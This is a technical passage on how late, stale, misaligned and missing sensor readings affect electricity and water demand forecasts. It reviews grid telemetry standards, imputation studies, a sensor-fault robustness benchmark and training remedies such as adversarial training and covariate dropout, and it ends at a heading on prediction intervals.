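A timing fault can mislead a forecaster even when every reading is correct, because the reading belongs to a different moment, whereas noise and drift make the reading itself wrong. Suppose a meter measures 9,000 MW at 14:00. The reading is late if it reaches the forecaster at 14:15 with its 14:00 timestamp. It is stale if the database shows it at 14:15 as a new measurement. It is misaligned if a clock error pairs it with the temperature from 13:00. If it never arrives, the record has a gap.

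Late readings and gaps show up in the timestamps, so software can allow for them. Stale and misaligned readings look like ordinary ones.

### How readings become late or stale

A reading passes through several devices on its way to the control room. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) splits the delay into the time the signal takes to travel, the time to put the message on the line, the wait behind other traffic and the processing time in each device. It models the total as a fixed delay plus a random one.

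The total delay in grid telemetry is small. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO)'s *Power System Data Communication Standard* (2023) requires power readings used to dispatch plants to be ready to send within 6 seconds of digitisation, and data such as the inputs to short-term forecasts within 22 seconds.

AEMO receives SCADA data roughly every four seconds, but generally not from retail customers, whose readings arrive later, in batches, through metering systems. The utility National Grid posts hourly load for its distribution companies once a month, about five business days after the month ends, so the public figures are between one and five weeks old when they appear.

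Software can also delay readings that arrived on time. In January 2024, the Australian market-data company Global-Roam was loading old files into its database, and the backlog blocked live SCADA readings for about 25 minutes, according to its notice *SCADA data load fail* (2024).

Stale readings often come from devices that transmit only when a value changes. AEMO lets such a device send nothing for up to five minutes while the value stays within a set band, which is 0.2% of the instrument's scale for dispatch data and 0.5% for most other data. On a 1,000 MW scale the wider band is 5 MW, so the error is small while the link works. If the link fails, AEMO's standard requires a quality flag after 30 seconds without communication. But some devices installed before September 2022 cannot produce flags, and their owners must set the flag to "good" artificially, so a good flag from one of these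 devices does not show that the reading is fresh.

AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviews 18 SCADA failures in the eastern and southern Australian states between January 2021 and November 2023. Five triggered no alarm and were found by control room staff. In some of the communication failures, staff noticed that the data looked slow or frozen. AEMO has an automatic alarm for frozen data, but it responds to the loss of all data from a region, network company or site, so it could miss a single stuck channel.

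### How channels shift and gaps open

Control centres collect readings at different moments, so the values in one snapshot differ in age. PJM updates its analogue readings every ten seconds, according to *Dynamic Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in the Electrical Grid* (2020). *Uncertainty Error Modeling for Non-Linear State Estimation With Unsynchronized SCADA* (2022) simulated a network whose SCADA meters reported in 33 staggered groups, every one, two or four seconds. Adjusting the weight on the readings over time cut the error in the estimated state of the grid by about 38%. Age differences of a few seconds matter in that calculation because it combines SCADA with much faster instruments, but they don't matter for an hourly forecast.

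Clock faults can cut off readings entirely. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a control centre that lost its SCADA monitoring after replacing a failed GPS clock, because the network's time protocol had the wrong settings.

Whole-hour shifts usually come from timekeeping conventions. Australia's eastern electricity market runs on standard time all year, but Sydney's clocks move forward an hour for the summer, so weather data in Sydney time are then an hour off from the market data. If the temperature is rising 2 °C an hour in the morning and each degree adds 100 MW of load, temperatures that lag by an hour make the forecast about 200 MW too low. Like a constant thermometer offset, a lag does less harm if it is present throughout the training data.

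A database can also attach readings to the wrong channel. In October 2023 a new script misaligned 81 of about 12,000 data points in the SCADA database of Powerlink, Queensland's transmission company. Most of them were control signals for power plants. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* includes tests of timing faults, and a later section covers the results.

Gaps in readings range from seconds to days. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a break that cut off remote substations for 11 hours and 30 minutes. On 24 January 2021, AEMO lost SCADA data from every region of Australia's eastern market because of a software bug. The outage lasted from 15:46 to 16:56, according to the market news site WattClarity. AEMO's standard allows equipment that sends forecasting inputs to have up to 24 hours of serious outages in any 12 months, or about 0.3% of the time.

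Missing data can affect grid operation within minutes. On 5 February 2025, the loss of SCADA data from several facilities in Western Australia corrupted one of AEMO's forecasts, which put wrong inputs into the program that sets plants' output. AEMO replaced the schedules for three five-minute intervals and corrected two more (AEMO, *Affected Dispatch Interval Report*, 2025).

### What a delay costs

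If the newest reading is known to be d steps old, a forecast for h steps ahead has a horizon of h + d steps, counted from that reading.

A first-order autoregressive process shows how much this costs. Let x be the amount by which demand differs from its usual level for the hour, and suppose

x(t + 1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t + 1)

where u is a new random change with variance 1. The best forecast h steps ahead is 0.9ʰ times the current value, and the variance of its error is

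1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81ʰ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.81ʰ) / 0.19

With fresh data, the one-step variance is 1.00. With data three steps old, the forecast covers four steps and the variance is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.53, or about 3.00.

That assumes the forecaster allows for the age of the data. If it treats the old value as current, it multiplies by 0.9 instead of 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The variance of x is 1/0.19 = 5.26, so the mistake adds (0.9 − 0.656)² × 5.26 = 0.31 to the error variance, bringing it to 3.31.

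| Steps ahead | Fresh data | Three steps old, age known | Three steps old, taken as current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.31 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.06 | 4.23 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 5.04 | 5.07 |
| 24 | 5.23 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

At 24 steps ahead, the delay adds about 0.3% to the forecast error, because the latest reading is almost no help in predicting x that far ahead.

Stale data does more harm when demand changes quickly. If demand rises by 600 MW per hour in the early morning, a reading 15 minutes old is 150 MW too low. A model that receives the correct timestamp can add the usual 150 MW. A model that treats the old value as current will be 150 MW low every morning, and high every evening as demand falls. These errors tend to cancel over a full day, so a check of average bias can miss the fault.

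Wind forecasts lose accuracy quickly as their input data ages. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, trained forecasters on 15-minute output from eight neighbouring wind plants in northern New York. For one 100 MW plant, the normalised root-mean-square error of the better of their two models was 2.58% at 15 minutes ahead, 7.97% at one hour, 11.69% at two hours and 14.74% at four. By the h + d rule, readings 45 minutes late would turn the 15-minute forecast into a one-hour forecast and roughly triple its error. Readings two hours late would raise the error of the two-hour forecast by about a quarter.

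Any utility can make the same estimate by comparing its forecaster's error at h with its error at h + d. A lag of a few minutes has a negligible effect on a day-ahead demand forecast. A water utility whose flow loggers upload every six hours has data three hours old on average. This delay makes its forecast for the next hour much less accurate but has little effect on its forecast of tomorrow's total.

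Fresher data do not always give better forecasts, though. *Timely Communications for Remote Inference* (2024) proves that fresher data are better when the series is close to a Markov chain, in which the latest value contains all the information the past provides about the future. The autoregressive example is a Markov chain, but demand with a daily cycle is not. To forecast demand at 18:00 tomorrow from a single reading, a utility would do better with today's 18:00 reading than with one taken nine hours later, at 03:00.

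### Outcomes come later still

A deployed forecaster's inputs and outcomes arrive with separate delays. Faster telemetry can cut the input delay to almost nothing, but the outcome of an H-step forecast is known only after H steps plus any reporting lag L.

For the forecast that ISO-NE posts by 09:30 on a Monday, the outcome for 17:00 to 18:00 on Tuesday is not known for 32.5 hours, and the outcome for the last hour of the following Sunday is not known for more than six days. A utility that issues a 24-hour-ahead forecast every hour, with a one-hour reporting lag, always has 25 forecasts it cannot yet score.

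Late inputs make the forecast worse, while late outcomes leave it unchanged but slow every correction that depends on past errors. If a heat wave changes how people use power on Monday evening, the utility can see the change that night from the errors of its one-hour-ahead forecasts. The errors of the day-ahead forecasts made that evening appear only on Tuesday evening, after the utility has committed its plants for the day. Later sections cover how this delay affects adjusting intervals and updating the model.

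### Forecasting with late inputs

When the lag is constant, the simplest repair is to train the forecaster for the horizon it really faces, h + d steps. When the lag varies, the utility can fill in the recent past before forecasting the future:

1. Starting from the newest reading, forecast each missing value up to the present.
2. Append those values to the input history.
3. Run the usual forecaster on the completed window.

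In the autoregressive example, suppose the newest reading is 10 and is three steps old. The filled-in values are 9, 8.1 and 7.29, and the one-step forecast is 6.56, the same as the direct four-step forecast. However, a 90% prediction interval sized for fresh data would contain only about 66% of outcomes, because the true error variance is 3.00 rather than 1.00. Networks with nonlinear responses can also lose some accuracy, because a single best guess for each missing value leaves out the uncertainty around it.

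The alternative is to give the forecaster the latest value of each channel together with its age. In the example, the right weight for a one-step forecast is 0.90 on a fresh reading, 0.66 on one three steps old and 0.25 on one twelve steps old. The forecaster can learn such weights only from training data with realistic ages, which ordinary archives lack. Utilities often recover missing readings afterwards, as Stratigakos and Andrianesis point out, so the archive looks complete even though some values were missing when the forecast was made. Storing each reading's arrival time beside its measurement time avoids this problem.

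Wind forecasters usually fill a gap by simply repeating the last measured value until a new one arrives, which leaves the model with a stale reading. Stratigakos and Andrianesis compared this method, called forward-filling, with models that receive a marker for each missing reading and change their weights accordingly. The linear version uses the weights w + Dα, where w holds the ordinary weights, α holds the markers, and D holds the correction to each weight for each missing reading. During training, an algorithm searches for the combination of missing readings that increases the forecast error most and fits the weights to keep that error low. It also splits the possible combinations into groups and fits separate weights for each group.

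For 15-minute forecasts, the algorithm first split the cases by whether the target plant's own latest reading was available. When it was missing, the algorithm next split them by whether the latest reading was available from a neighbouring plant whose output closely follows the target's.

The researchers simulated outages on real data. In each 15-minute step, a working feed had a 5% to 20% chance of failing, and a failed feed had a 0%, 80% or 90% chance of staying down. At 90%, the average outage lasts two and a half hours, and in the harshest setting about two-thirds of all readings are missing. When outages lasted a single step, forward-filling was the best method and was nearly as accurate as forecasting with complete data. When they lasted longer, the adaptive forecasters were considerably better.

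In the harshest setting, incomplete data roughly tripled the adaptive linear model's error at 15 minutes ahead, adding 5.56 percentage points. At four hours ahead, it raised the error by only 1.71 points, or about 10%, because the model then relied mostly on a weather-based forecast that was always available. In the harshest 15-minute test, the error was 16.06% with a single group and 7.51% with 20 groups, and using 100 groups did little better.

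The simulated outages were unrelated to the wind. Real ones may coincide with storms, when output changes fastest and an old reading is least useful, so forecasts could lose more accuracy in operation.

### Filling gaps in smart-meter records

Gaps in stored data are a separate problem, because the utility can wait for later readings before it fills them. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Advanced Imputation Methods for Missing Values* (Stojcheska, Markovska and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,428 commercial and industrial smart meters in North Macedonia over 25 months. Every meter had gaps, and together they lost 651,652 hours of readings, about 37 hours per meter or 0.2% of the total. The longest gap was six hours or less for 59% of the meters, between six hours and a day for 34%, and between a day and a week for 7%. These figures understate the missing data across the network, because the study excluded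 meters with outages longer than a week.

The gaps also clustered in time and were most common around 02:00, around 06:00, and between 09:00 and 11:00, when many businesses are busiest.

To compare filling methods, the researchers hid stretches of valid data and measured how well each method restored them. In every meter's record, they placed one gap of each of 11 lengths, from one hour to one week. They did this five times, creating almost a million gaps.

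The most accurate method, the optimally weighted average, blends two estimates. One is a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first reading after it. The other is the average for the same hour and weekday within eight days on either side. The weight on the straight line is e^(−αk), where k is the number of hours to the nearest valid reading, so the line counts less towards the middle of a long gap. The researchers chose α for each gap length in trials on 300 meters, with these results:

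| Gap length | Best α | Mean absolute error (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0.186 |
| 4 hours | 0.25 | 0.286 |
| 8 hours | 0.5 | 0.334 |
| 24 hours | 0.5 | 0.356 |
| 168 hours | 0.5 | 0.369 |

For a one-hour gap, the straight line alone is best. With α at 0.5, its weight falls to about 14% four hours from the nearest reading, so the filled value comes mostly from the historical average. The error then levels off, much as the error added by delay does at long horizons. As a result, the error per hour is only about 10% higher for a week-long gap than for an eight-hour gap.

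A second method, SoftImpute, fills a meter's gap from the patterns of other meters. It works because ten patterns explain 97.76% of the variation across the network. It was less accurate than the weighted average but steady. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses daily load profiles and rebuilds them, did worst overall. It predicted each missing day's shape from the calendar alone, so its error was the same for an hour-long gap as for a week-long one.

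That ranking applies to historical records and may not hold for live forecasting. The weighted average needs the first reading after the gap and often readings from the following week, which are not available live. Without the first reading after the gap, straight-line interpolation becomes a forward-fill. The autoencoder needs no neighbouring readings, so it would lose nothing in live use. The test also placed its gaps at random, while real gaps cluster in business hours, when consumption at many sites is harder to estimate.

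It is less clear how much the filling method affects the forecast. Hussain, Giangrande and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effect of Error Estimation on Random Missing Data Patterns*, removed 5% to 40% of a year's hourly readings from a commercial building in Bergamo, Italy, filled them in several ways and trained an LSTM on each result. Machine-learning methods for filling the gaps led to better forecasts than statistical or hybrid ones. But removing hours independently at random leaves short gaps, averaging under two hours even at 40%, and long outages are harder to handle.

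Biswas, Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Load Forecasting on a Highly Sparse Electrical Load Dataset Using Gaussian Interpolation*, forecast the load of a university campus in Dhaka from a record with about 62% of readings missing. They replaced each missing value with a random draw from a normal distribution fitted to that hour of the day. Their best forecaster, an LSTM, had a MAPE of 10.67%, compared with 1.55% on a complete record from the Dayton area of PJM. Missing data explain only part of that difference, because a campus's load is much more erratic than a region's. The researchers also filled the gaps before splitting the data for training and testing, so they scored the forecasts partly against random draws that no model could predict. Leaving the filled hours out of the scoring would have avoided this.

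## Which forecasters and training methods withstand sensor faults

Utilities usually choose a forecaster by comparing errors on past data, with gaps filled and obvious faults removed. Forecasters with nearly the same error on this clean data can respond very differently when a sensor freezes or drifts. SensorFault-Bench, the test suite introduced in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, measures these differences for seven forecasters and seven remedies.

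### How the test works

The researchers corrupt a forecaster's input history and compare its forecast with the clean recorded outcome, so any rise in error comes from the fault in the input. They use four hourly datasets and give every forecaster the previous 96 hours of data.

| Dataset | What the model forecasts | Input channels | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbine | Power output of one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm | 65 | 6 hours |
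| Transformer | All seven channels of an electricity transformer's telemetry, including oil temperature | 7 | 96 hours |
| Air quality | Fine-particle pollution at one station in Beijing | 12 | 6 hours |
| Traffic | Road occupancy at 862 freeway sensors near San Francisco | 862 | 96 hours |

Eight faults cover wrong values, wrong timing and lost data. The strengths below are in standard deviations of each channel in the training data.

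| Fault | Effect on a channel | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A constant offset over the whole window | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Readings shrink towards the average | A quarter of the true swing |
| Noise | Independent random errors | 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | One reading jumps | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the window runs too slowly | 5 times slower |
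| Time compression | Half the window runs too fast, then repeats the last value | 10 times faster |
| Stuck sensor | The channel repeats an old value | Nearly the whole window |
| Missing data | Every channel repeats an old value at once | Half the window |

For each test window, the researchers draw a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The severity sets the strength of the fault and the number of faulty channels, up to half of them. Missing data, however, always affects every channel. Forecasters receive no marker for a frozen or missing reading, unlike the wind models of Stratigakos and Andrianesis.

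The benchmark reports three measures. Clean error is the mean squared error without faults, on a scale where 1 is the variance of the training data. Worst-scenario degradation is the highest degradation under any of the eight faults, and worst-scenario error is the mean squared error under that fault. Since the errors are squared, a degradation of 1.21 means the root-mean-square error rises by 10%.

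Averaging makes these ratios look mild. In the turbine test, the simplest forecaster repeats the last power reading. Noise adds its own variance to that forecaster's squared error, but only in the roughly one in four windows where it reaches the power channel. Averaged over all severities, the error formula for linear forecasters predicts an increase of 0.126. The measured error rose by 0.125, from 0.389 to 0.514, which is a degradation ratio of 1.32. If the power meter had noise at full strength, the formula would give an error of about 1.39 and a degradation ratio of 3.6.

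The test injects one fault at a time. The researchers chose fault strengths to make datasets comparable and did not estimate how often such faults occur. The test also excludes persistent faults in the recorded outcomes, such as a meter that reads 50 MW high for months, which would lead the forecaster to predict 50 MW too high. It does not include a control loop either. When a water utility fills a reservoir according to a forecast, a bad forecast changes the tank levels used for the next one, and the error can grow in ways that a test on recorded data cannot reproduce. The researchers advise checking any forecaster against the operator's own recorded faults before using it.

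### The lowest clean error can mislead

Five of the seven forecasters are trained on each dataset. DLinear is a linear model, the GRU updates a running memory at each step, and ModernTCN slides learned filters along the series. PatchTST applies attention to short segments, and TSMixer alternates between mixing information across time and across channels. The other two are Chronos-2, a pretrained model used without further training, and a seasonal naive forecaster that repeats the last value or the last day.

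| Forecaster | Turbine: clean error | Degradation | Worst error | Transformer: clean error | Degradation | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.389 | 1.320 | 0.514 | 0.634 | 1.288 | 0.817 |
| DLinear | 0.340 | 1.259 | 0.428 | 0.438 | 1.251 | 0.548 |
| GRU | 0.346 | 1.064 | 0.368 | 0.664 | 1.064 | 0.707 |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 | 1.183 | 0.397 | 0.462 | 1.216 | 0.562 |
| TSMixer | 0.353 | 1.256 | 0.443 | 0.475 | 1.169 | 0.555 |
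| PatchTST | 0.354 | 1.202 | 0.426 | 0.431 | 1.312 | 0.566 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.401 | 1.160 | 0.466 | 0.496 | 1.448 | 0.718 |

On the turbine data, ModernTCN has the lowest error on clean inputs. The GRU's error is 0.010 higher than ModernTCN's on clean inputs but about 0.029 lower during faults, so the GRU has the lower average error only if such faults are present for roughly a quarter of the time or more, which few operators would tolerate.

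The same pattern is stronger in the traffic results. PatchTST has a clean error of 0.453 and a degradation ratio of 1.676, while ModernTCN has a clean error of 0.575 and a ratio of 1.265. Data gaps are the worst fault for both models, and during gaps ModernTCN has the lower error, at 0.728 against 0.759. But its average error would be lower only if gaps were present more than 80% of the time. A poor forecaster can also have a low ratio. On the transformer data, the GRU has the lowest ratio of all the models, but its clean error is higher than that of the naive forecast.

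The choice also depends on the assumed mix of faults. When the researchers drew mild severities more often, lowering the average severity from one-half to one-third, ModernTCN overtook the GRU by about 0.001 under faults on the turbine data, and PatchTST took the lead on the traffic data. The leaders on each measure stayed the same when the researchers retrained the models from two other random starting points, or when they subtracted the offsets and spikes instead of adding them.

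Clean error can fail to predict robustness even among versions of the same network. In one of three training runs on the air-quality data, PatchTST had a degradation of 3.46, against about 1.35 and 1.38 in the others, although its clean error was almost the same in all three. In that run, 14 PatchTST settings had a clean validation error within 3% of the best. The four that combined a wide network with a high learning rate were vulnerable to spikes and averaged a degradation of 2.39, while the other ten averaged 1.33. Selecting by clean validation error led to one of the vulnerable four. Adding a few spikes to the validation data would have revealed the difference.

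### Noise in some tasks, lost data in others

On the two datasets with a single target, wrong values, especially noise, did the most damage. On the two datasets where every channel is a target, the worst fault was almost always a stuck sensor or missing data, and this was mostly consistent across DLinear, the GRU and the other networks despite their different designs.

The datasets also differ in horizon and number of channels, so the researchers tested these factors separately on the transformer data. When the forecasters predicted only oil temperature, the worst fault changed from lost data to wrong values for all seven at 96 hours ahead and for six of the seven at six hours ahead. Changing only the horizon had little effect.

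A likely reason is that oil temperature changes slowly. An old value is still a good estimate, so a frozen sensor does little harm, while random errors are large compared with the small changes the forecaster tries to predict. The electrical loads in the other channels follow a daily cycle, which a frozen sensor misses. By the same logic, noise should matter more when a water utility forecasts the level of a large reservoir, and frozen meters should matter more when it forecasts flows in many districts.

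Ratios can be misleading here too. For oil temperature forecasts six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied errors by 5.6 to 7.5. Noise added about 0.14 to the naive forecaster's squared error, roughly the same as at 96 hours, but the ratio is large because the squared error on clean data was only 0.021.

The two timing faults speed up or slow down part of the record, but do not shift a whole channel by an hour or more, as a time-zone mistake does. Neither was the most harmful fault for any forecaster on any dataset. For Chronos-2, however, timing faults did more harm than wrong values on both all-channel datasets, raising its squared error by up to 18% on the transformer data and 32% on the traffic data.

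### Why Chronos-2 looks weak here and strong in load forecasting

Chronos-2 had the largest degradation on the transformer data (1.448) and the traffic data (1.911). On the two short-horizon tasks, its degradation was among the lowest, but its clean forecasts were no better than repeating the last reading. In contrast, when Kaljevic and colleagues tested Chronos-2, it gave the best load forecasts on all three of their datasets when the weather inputs were exact or mildly noisy.

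The two tests corrupt different inputs. Kaljevic and colleagues left the load history intact, so Chronos-2 could still use its daily pattern. SensorFault-Bench corrupts the history itself, including past values of the quantity being forecast. Chronos-2's two worst results on that benchmark both came from a stuck sensor. Noise and the other value faults raised its squared error by at most 15% on the transformer data and 12% on the traffic data.

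The tasks also differ. Load follows regular cycles, and Chronos-2 received the next day's weather for that task. The turbine forecast had no weather forecast to draw on, which makes the last reading hard to beat at short range. SensorFault-Bench also limits the history to four days, too short to contain a weekly cycle. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) identifies long histories, covariates and continuous retraining as important for the lowest load errors. It also reports that Chronos-2 is weak on rare events and long horizons, and a 96-hour forecast from a frozen channel probably involves both.

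The two sets of results also agree more than the rankings suggest. Chronos-2 was more sensitive to noise than TimesNet in the New England load test too, where noise at λ = 1 multiplied the mean absolute error of zero-shot Chronos-2 by 1.43 and that of TimesNet by 1.14. Chronos-2 still had the lower error at mild noise levels because its lead on clean data was large.

Ordinary differences in weather data may have little effect on forecast accuracy. Obermeier and colleagues tested Chronos-2 with four combinations of weather sources for past and future hours, and its median normalised error in forecasting German load stayed between 0.023 and 0.025.

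It is still unclear why frozen channels degrade Chronos-2's forecasts so much. SensorFault-Bench suggests that a model not trained on the task must infer from context whether a flat stretch is a fault or a quiet period. One could test this by marking frozen readings in the model's input and checking whether the error falls.

### Training on corrupted data

The researchers tested each remedy on the five trained forecasters, comparing each forecaster with and without it. The table gives the average change in worst-scenario degradation, so a negative number is an improvement. RevIN's averages leave out PatchTST, which already normalises each window.

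| Remedy | Turbine | Transformer | Air quality | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.059 | 0.000 | −0.136 | +0.023 |
| Random perturbation | −0.036 | −0.004 | −0.146 | +0.011 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.039 | −0.025 |
| Ensemble | −0.023 | −0.005 | +0.007 | −0.019 |
| Randomised smoothing | −0.002 | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.021 |
| Adaptive robust loss | +0.144 | +0.001 | −0.024 | −0.007 |
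| Instance normalisation (RevIN) | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.053 | +0.267 |

Adversarial training prepares a network for the small input errors that would hurt it most:

1. For each reading in a training window, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the forecast error.
2. Move every reading a small step in the harmful direction, without letting it go further than a fixed distance from its true value.
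3. Repeat these steps a few times.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered window, using the true outcome.

Adversarial training worked well where wrong values were the main problem, reducing average degradation on both the air-quality and turbine datasets in all three training runs. On the air-quality data, it cut DLinear's degradation from 1.63 to 1.29 and its error under the worst fault from 0.536 to 0.425. On the turbine data, it lowered TSMixer's clean error from 0.353 to 0.336, matching the best forecaster trained without it, and its worst-scenario error from 0.443 to 0.373. The GRU was already the most robust, and its error under its worst fault fell from 0.368 to 0.353.

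On the traffic data, it lowered the error but raised degradation, the ratio of error under the worst fault to clean error. TSMixer's clean error fell from 0.631 to 0.570, while its error under the worst fault fell less, from 0.814 to 0.783. An operator should accept the higher ratio because the forecasts were better in both conditions, so error under the worst fault deserves at least as much attention as degradation.

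Random perturbation is simpler than adversarial training because it adds random errors to the training windows without calculating which errors do the most harm. For small errors, it amounts to Bishop's penalty on steep slopes. Its results resemble those of adversarial training, but it can raise the error on clean data more. On the air-quality data, it raised the average clean error by 0.026, mostly because TSMixer's rose by 0.105.

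Neither method helped much with lost data. A network with gentler slopes is less sensitive to small errors in each reading, but a frozen channel has lost its daily cycle. Small perturbations in training never produce an input window without that cycle.

Fault augmentation trains forecasters on simulated faults. To avoid training on the test faults, the researchers used seven related but different kinds, including offsets that grow over the window, readings scaled up by as much as a factor of two, clipped peaks, and short bursts of lost data. The clearest average gain was on the traffic data, where lost data was the main problem, but it came entirely from PatchTST, whose degradation fell from 1.676 to 1.502. The other four forecasters got slightly worse on average. On the turbine and air-quality data, augmentation helped on average in some training runs and hurt in others.

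Fault augmentation reduced degradation more when the researchers chose the final model by its lowest error on corrupted validation data rather than on clean validation data. The average reduction grew from 0.019 to 0.044 on the turbine data and from 0.025 to 0.065 on the traffic data, with little effect on clean error. The validation faults were probably the same kinds as the test faults, so the gains may be smaller for faults that nobody anticipated. Still, this selection method adds almost no work, because a utility usually trains many versions of a model anyway.

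An ensemble combines the forecasts of several trained networks, for example by taking their mean or median. This reliably improves accuracy but gives little protection against a particular fault. In the main run, ensembles lowered the average error under the worst fault by 0.007 to 0.037 on all four datasets, and they lowered clean error on all four in every run. They changed degradation much less, because all the members read the same faulty sensor, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they share.

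Randomised smoothing does not change the trained network. At forecast time it makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, discards the most extreme forecasts and averages the rest. If a sensor has drifted, every copy contains the same offset, so averaging does not remove it. The method had almost no effect on three datasets. On the traffic data it reduced degradation by 0.021, but error rose by 0.011 on clean data and by 0.008 under the worst fault.

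The adaptive robust loss gives less weight to the largest forecast errors during training. It raised the average error under the worst fault by 0.102 on the turbine data and by 0.100 on the traffic data. On the traffic data, it also raised the error without faults by 0.075.

### When instance normalisation helps and when it hurts

Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) was the only remedy that increased average degradation on all four datasets, and it did so in all three training runs. On clean data it helped long-horizon forecasts more than any other method, lowering the average squared error by 0.045 on the transformer data and 0.063 on the traffic data. Under the worst fault, the average error rose by 0.010 on the transformer data and 0.071 on the traffic data.

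As derived earlier, RevIN passes an offset shared by the whole window into the forecast in full. A stuck sensor can cause a larger error. Suppose a load meter freezes at the evening peak for the entire window. The window's mean is then the peak and its standard deviation is zero, so reversing the normalisation gives a nearly flat forecast at peak level. A forecaster that relies partly on a fixed constant would pull the forecast back towards the usual average. Consistent with this, RevIN increased degradation under both drift and stuck sensors on every dataset, although the researchers did not isolate the cause.

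The averages combine opposite results for the GRU. Adding RevIN raised its worst-scenario error on the turbine data from 0.368 to 0.501. On the transformer data, the GRU was so inaccurate without RevIN that adding it lowered the worst-scenario error from 0.707 to 0.667, even though degradation rose from 1.06 to 1.27.

When mild faults were drawn more often, the average error under the worst fault on the transformer data was 0.029 lower with RevIN than without it. RevIN will therefore probably help a utility with fast-growing demand and well-maintained meters, because most changes of level in its data are real. A utility forecasting from a single poorly maintained flow meter has more reason to avoid it.

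### Dropping whole covariates during training

The remedies so far protect every input in the same way. Covariates can have separate protection, because a forecaster can fall back on the history of the target when a weather feed fails. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, tested a very simple way to teach it this. "Exogenous" is another word for covariates, and the method adds one line to the training code:

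1. At each training step, switch off each covariate with a probability of 30%, setting it to zero for all past and future hours. Zero is the average value, because the data are standardised.
2. Multiply the remaining covariates by 1/0.7, so that the expected input stays the same.
3. Train as usual. In operation, use every covariate without scaling.

With a single covariate and a linear forecaster, dropout reduces the slope that minimises the training error to 0.7 times its true value. In the earlier temperature example, the slope would drop from 100 to 70 MW per degree, which is the best slope for temperature noise of about 3.3 °C. Dropout thus allows for unreliable covariates without a model of their errors. When several covariates overlap, it also discourages the network from depending on any one of them.

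In their main test, Hu and Ai forecast electricity prices a day ahead in five markets, including Nord Pool and PJM, using covariates that included load and generation forecasts. They corrupted the covariates in three ways, by adding noise as large as each covariate's standard deviation, by shifting all covariates by 3 to 24 hours, and by setting every covariate to zero to simulate missing data. They left the price history clean. The table shows how far each model's squared error was above or below that of PatchTST using the price history alone, so a positive number means that the covariates made the forecast worse overall.

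| Covariates | DAG | DAG with dropout | TimeXer | TimeXer with dropout | BoundEx | BoundEx with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −27.5% | −26.1% | −17.9% | −17.3% | −16.5% | −11.9% |
| Noisy | +32.2% | +3.4% | +34.3% | +25.1% | +28.9% | +11.3% |
| Misaligned | +24.8% | −7.9% | +19.0% | +7.1% | +1.3% | −1.4% |
| Missing | +23.7% | −4.3% | +27.5% | +13.2% | +28.3% | +3.6% |

DAG, a network that learns how covariates relate to the target across time and across channels, improved the most with dropout. Dropout made it 1.4 percentage points worse on clean data and 28.8 points better under noise, so it gives a net benefit if the covariates are this noisy more than about 5% of the time. Two other networks, iTransformer and CrossLinear, also improved under every fault. But their results are weak evidence for dropout, because they trained unreliably and were less accurate than the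 history-only forecaster even with clean covariates.

A higher dropout rate protected DAG better against noise. At 70%, its error under noise was 6.2% below the history-only level, but its advantage on clean data shrank to 21.9%. Choosing 70% over 30% is worthwhile only if the covariates are badly corrupted about 30% of the time.

### Why a bounded architecture did no better

BoundEx is a network that Hu and Ai built to find out whether robustness needs a special design. One part of it forecasts from the target's history alone. Another part uses the covariates to rescale and shift the first part's internal signal, and a gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of that adjustment to apply:

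output = (1 − gate) × history signal + gate × adjusted signal

When the gate is 0, the covariates have no influence. The gate was meant to close when they became unreliable.

The gate stayed open when covariates were noisy or missing. For the price forecasts, the average gate in the model trained with dropout was 0.73 with clean covariates, 0.66 with noisy ones, and 0.60 when every covariate was missing. Without dropout, the gate closed slightly more when data were missing, to 0.55, yet the forecasts were much worse. Training on clean covariates rewards the network for using them and includes no examples of noise, so it probably did not teach the network when to shut them out. The bound also gives limited protection, because it limits the change to a fraction of the adjustment, but the adjustment itself has no limit and can grow with the error in the covariates.

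The fallback to the history signal still helped. For electricity prices under noise, BoundEx with neither the fallback nor dropout was 81% worse than the history-only forecaster. The fallback alone reduced that gap to 29%, dropout alone to 26%, and both together to 11%. For daily water levels at Rapel, a hydropower reservoir in Chile, the fallback cut the excess error under noise from 166% to 2%, while dropout alone left it at 116%.

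DAG has no such bound, but with dropout it beat BoundEx with dropout on average in all three of Hu and Ai's domains (prices, the reservoir and weather measurements). At Rapel under noise, DAG's error with dropout was 16.8% below the history-only level, while BoundEx's was 3.0% above it. DAG's error there was already 13.4% below that level without dropout, so a utility with a similar reservoir would gain only a little from adding it.

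Dropout does not help in every condition. On ten-minute weather data, it reduced DAG's advantage under misalignment from 19.3% to 12.8%, and on clean data from 43.8% to 39.2%. The missing-data test also favours dropout because it sets covariates to zero, exactly as in training, whereas a real weather feed that fails is more likely to repeat its last value or send a plausible wrong one. Hu and Ai never corrupted the target's own history, so their results do not show that dropout protects against a fault in the main demand meter. A forecaster trained with dropout depends more heavily on that meter than one trained without it.

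## What corrupted data do to prediction intervals

A utility that uses a prediction interval to decide how much reserve to buy depends on the interval's coverage as well as on the point forecast. Corrupted data can raise or lower coverage, and coverage can fall sharply even when the point forecast hardly changes. The effect depends partly on how the utility constructs its intervals.

### Quantile outputs

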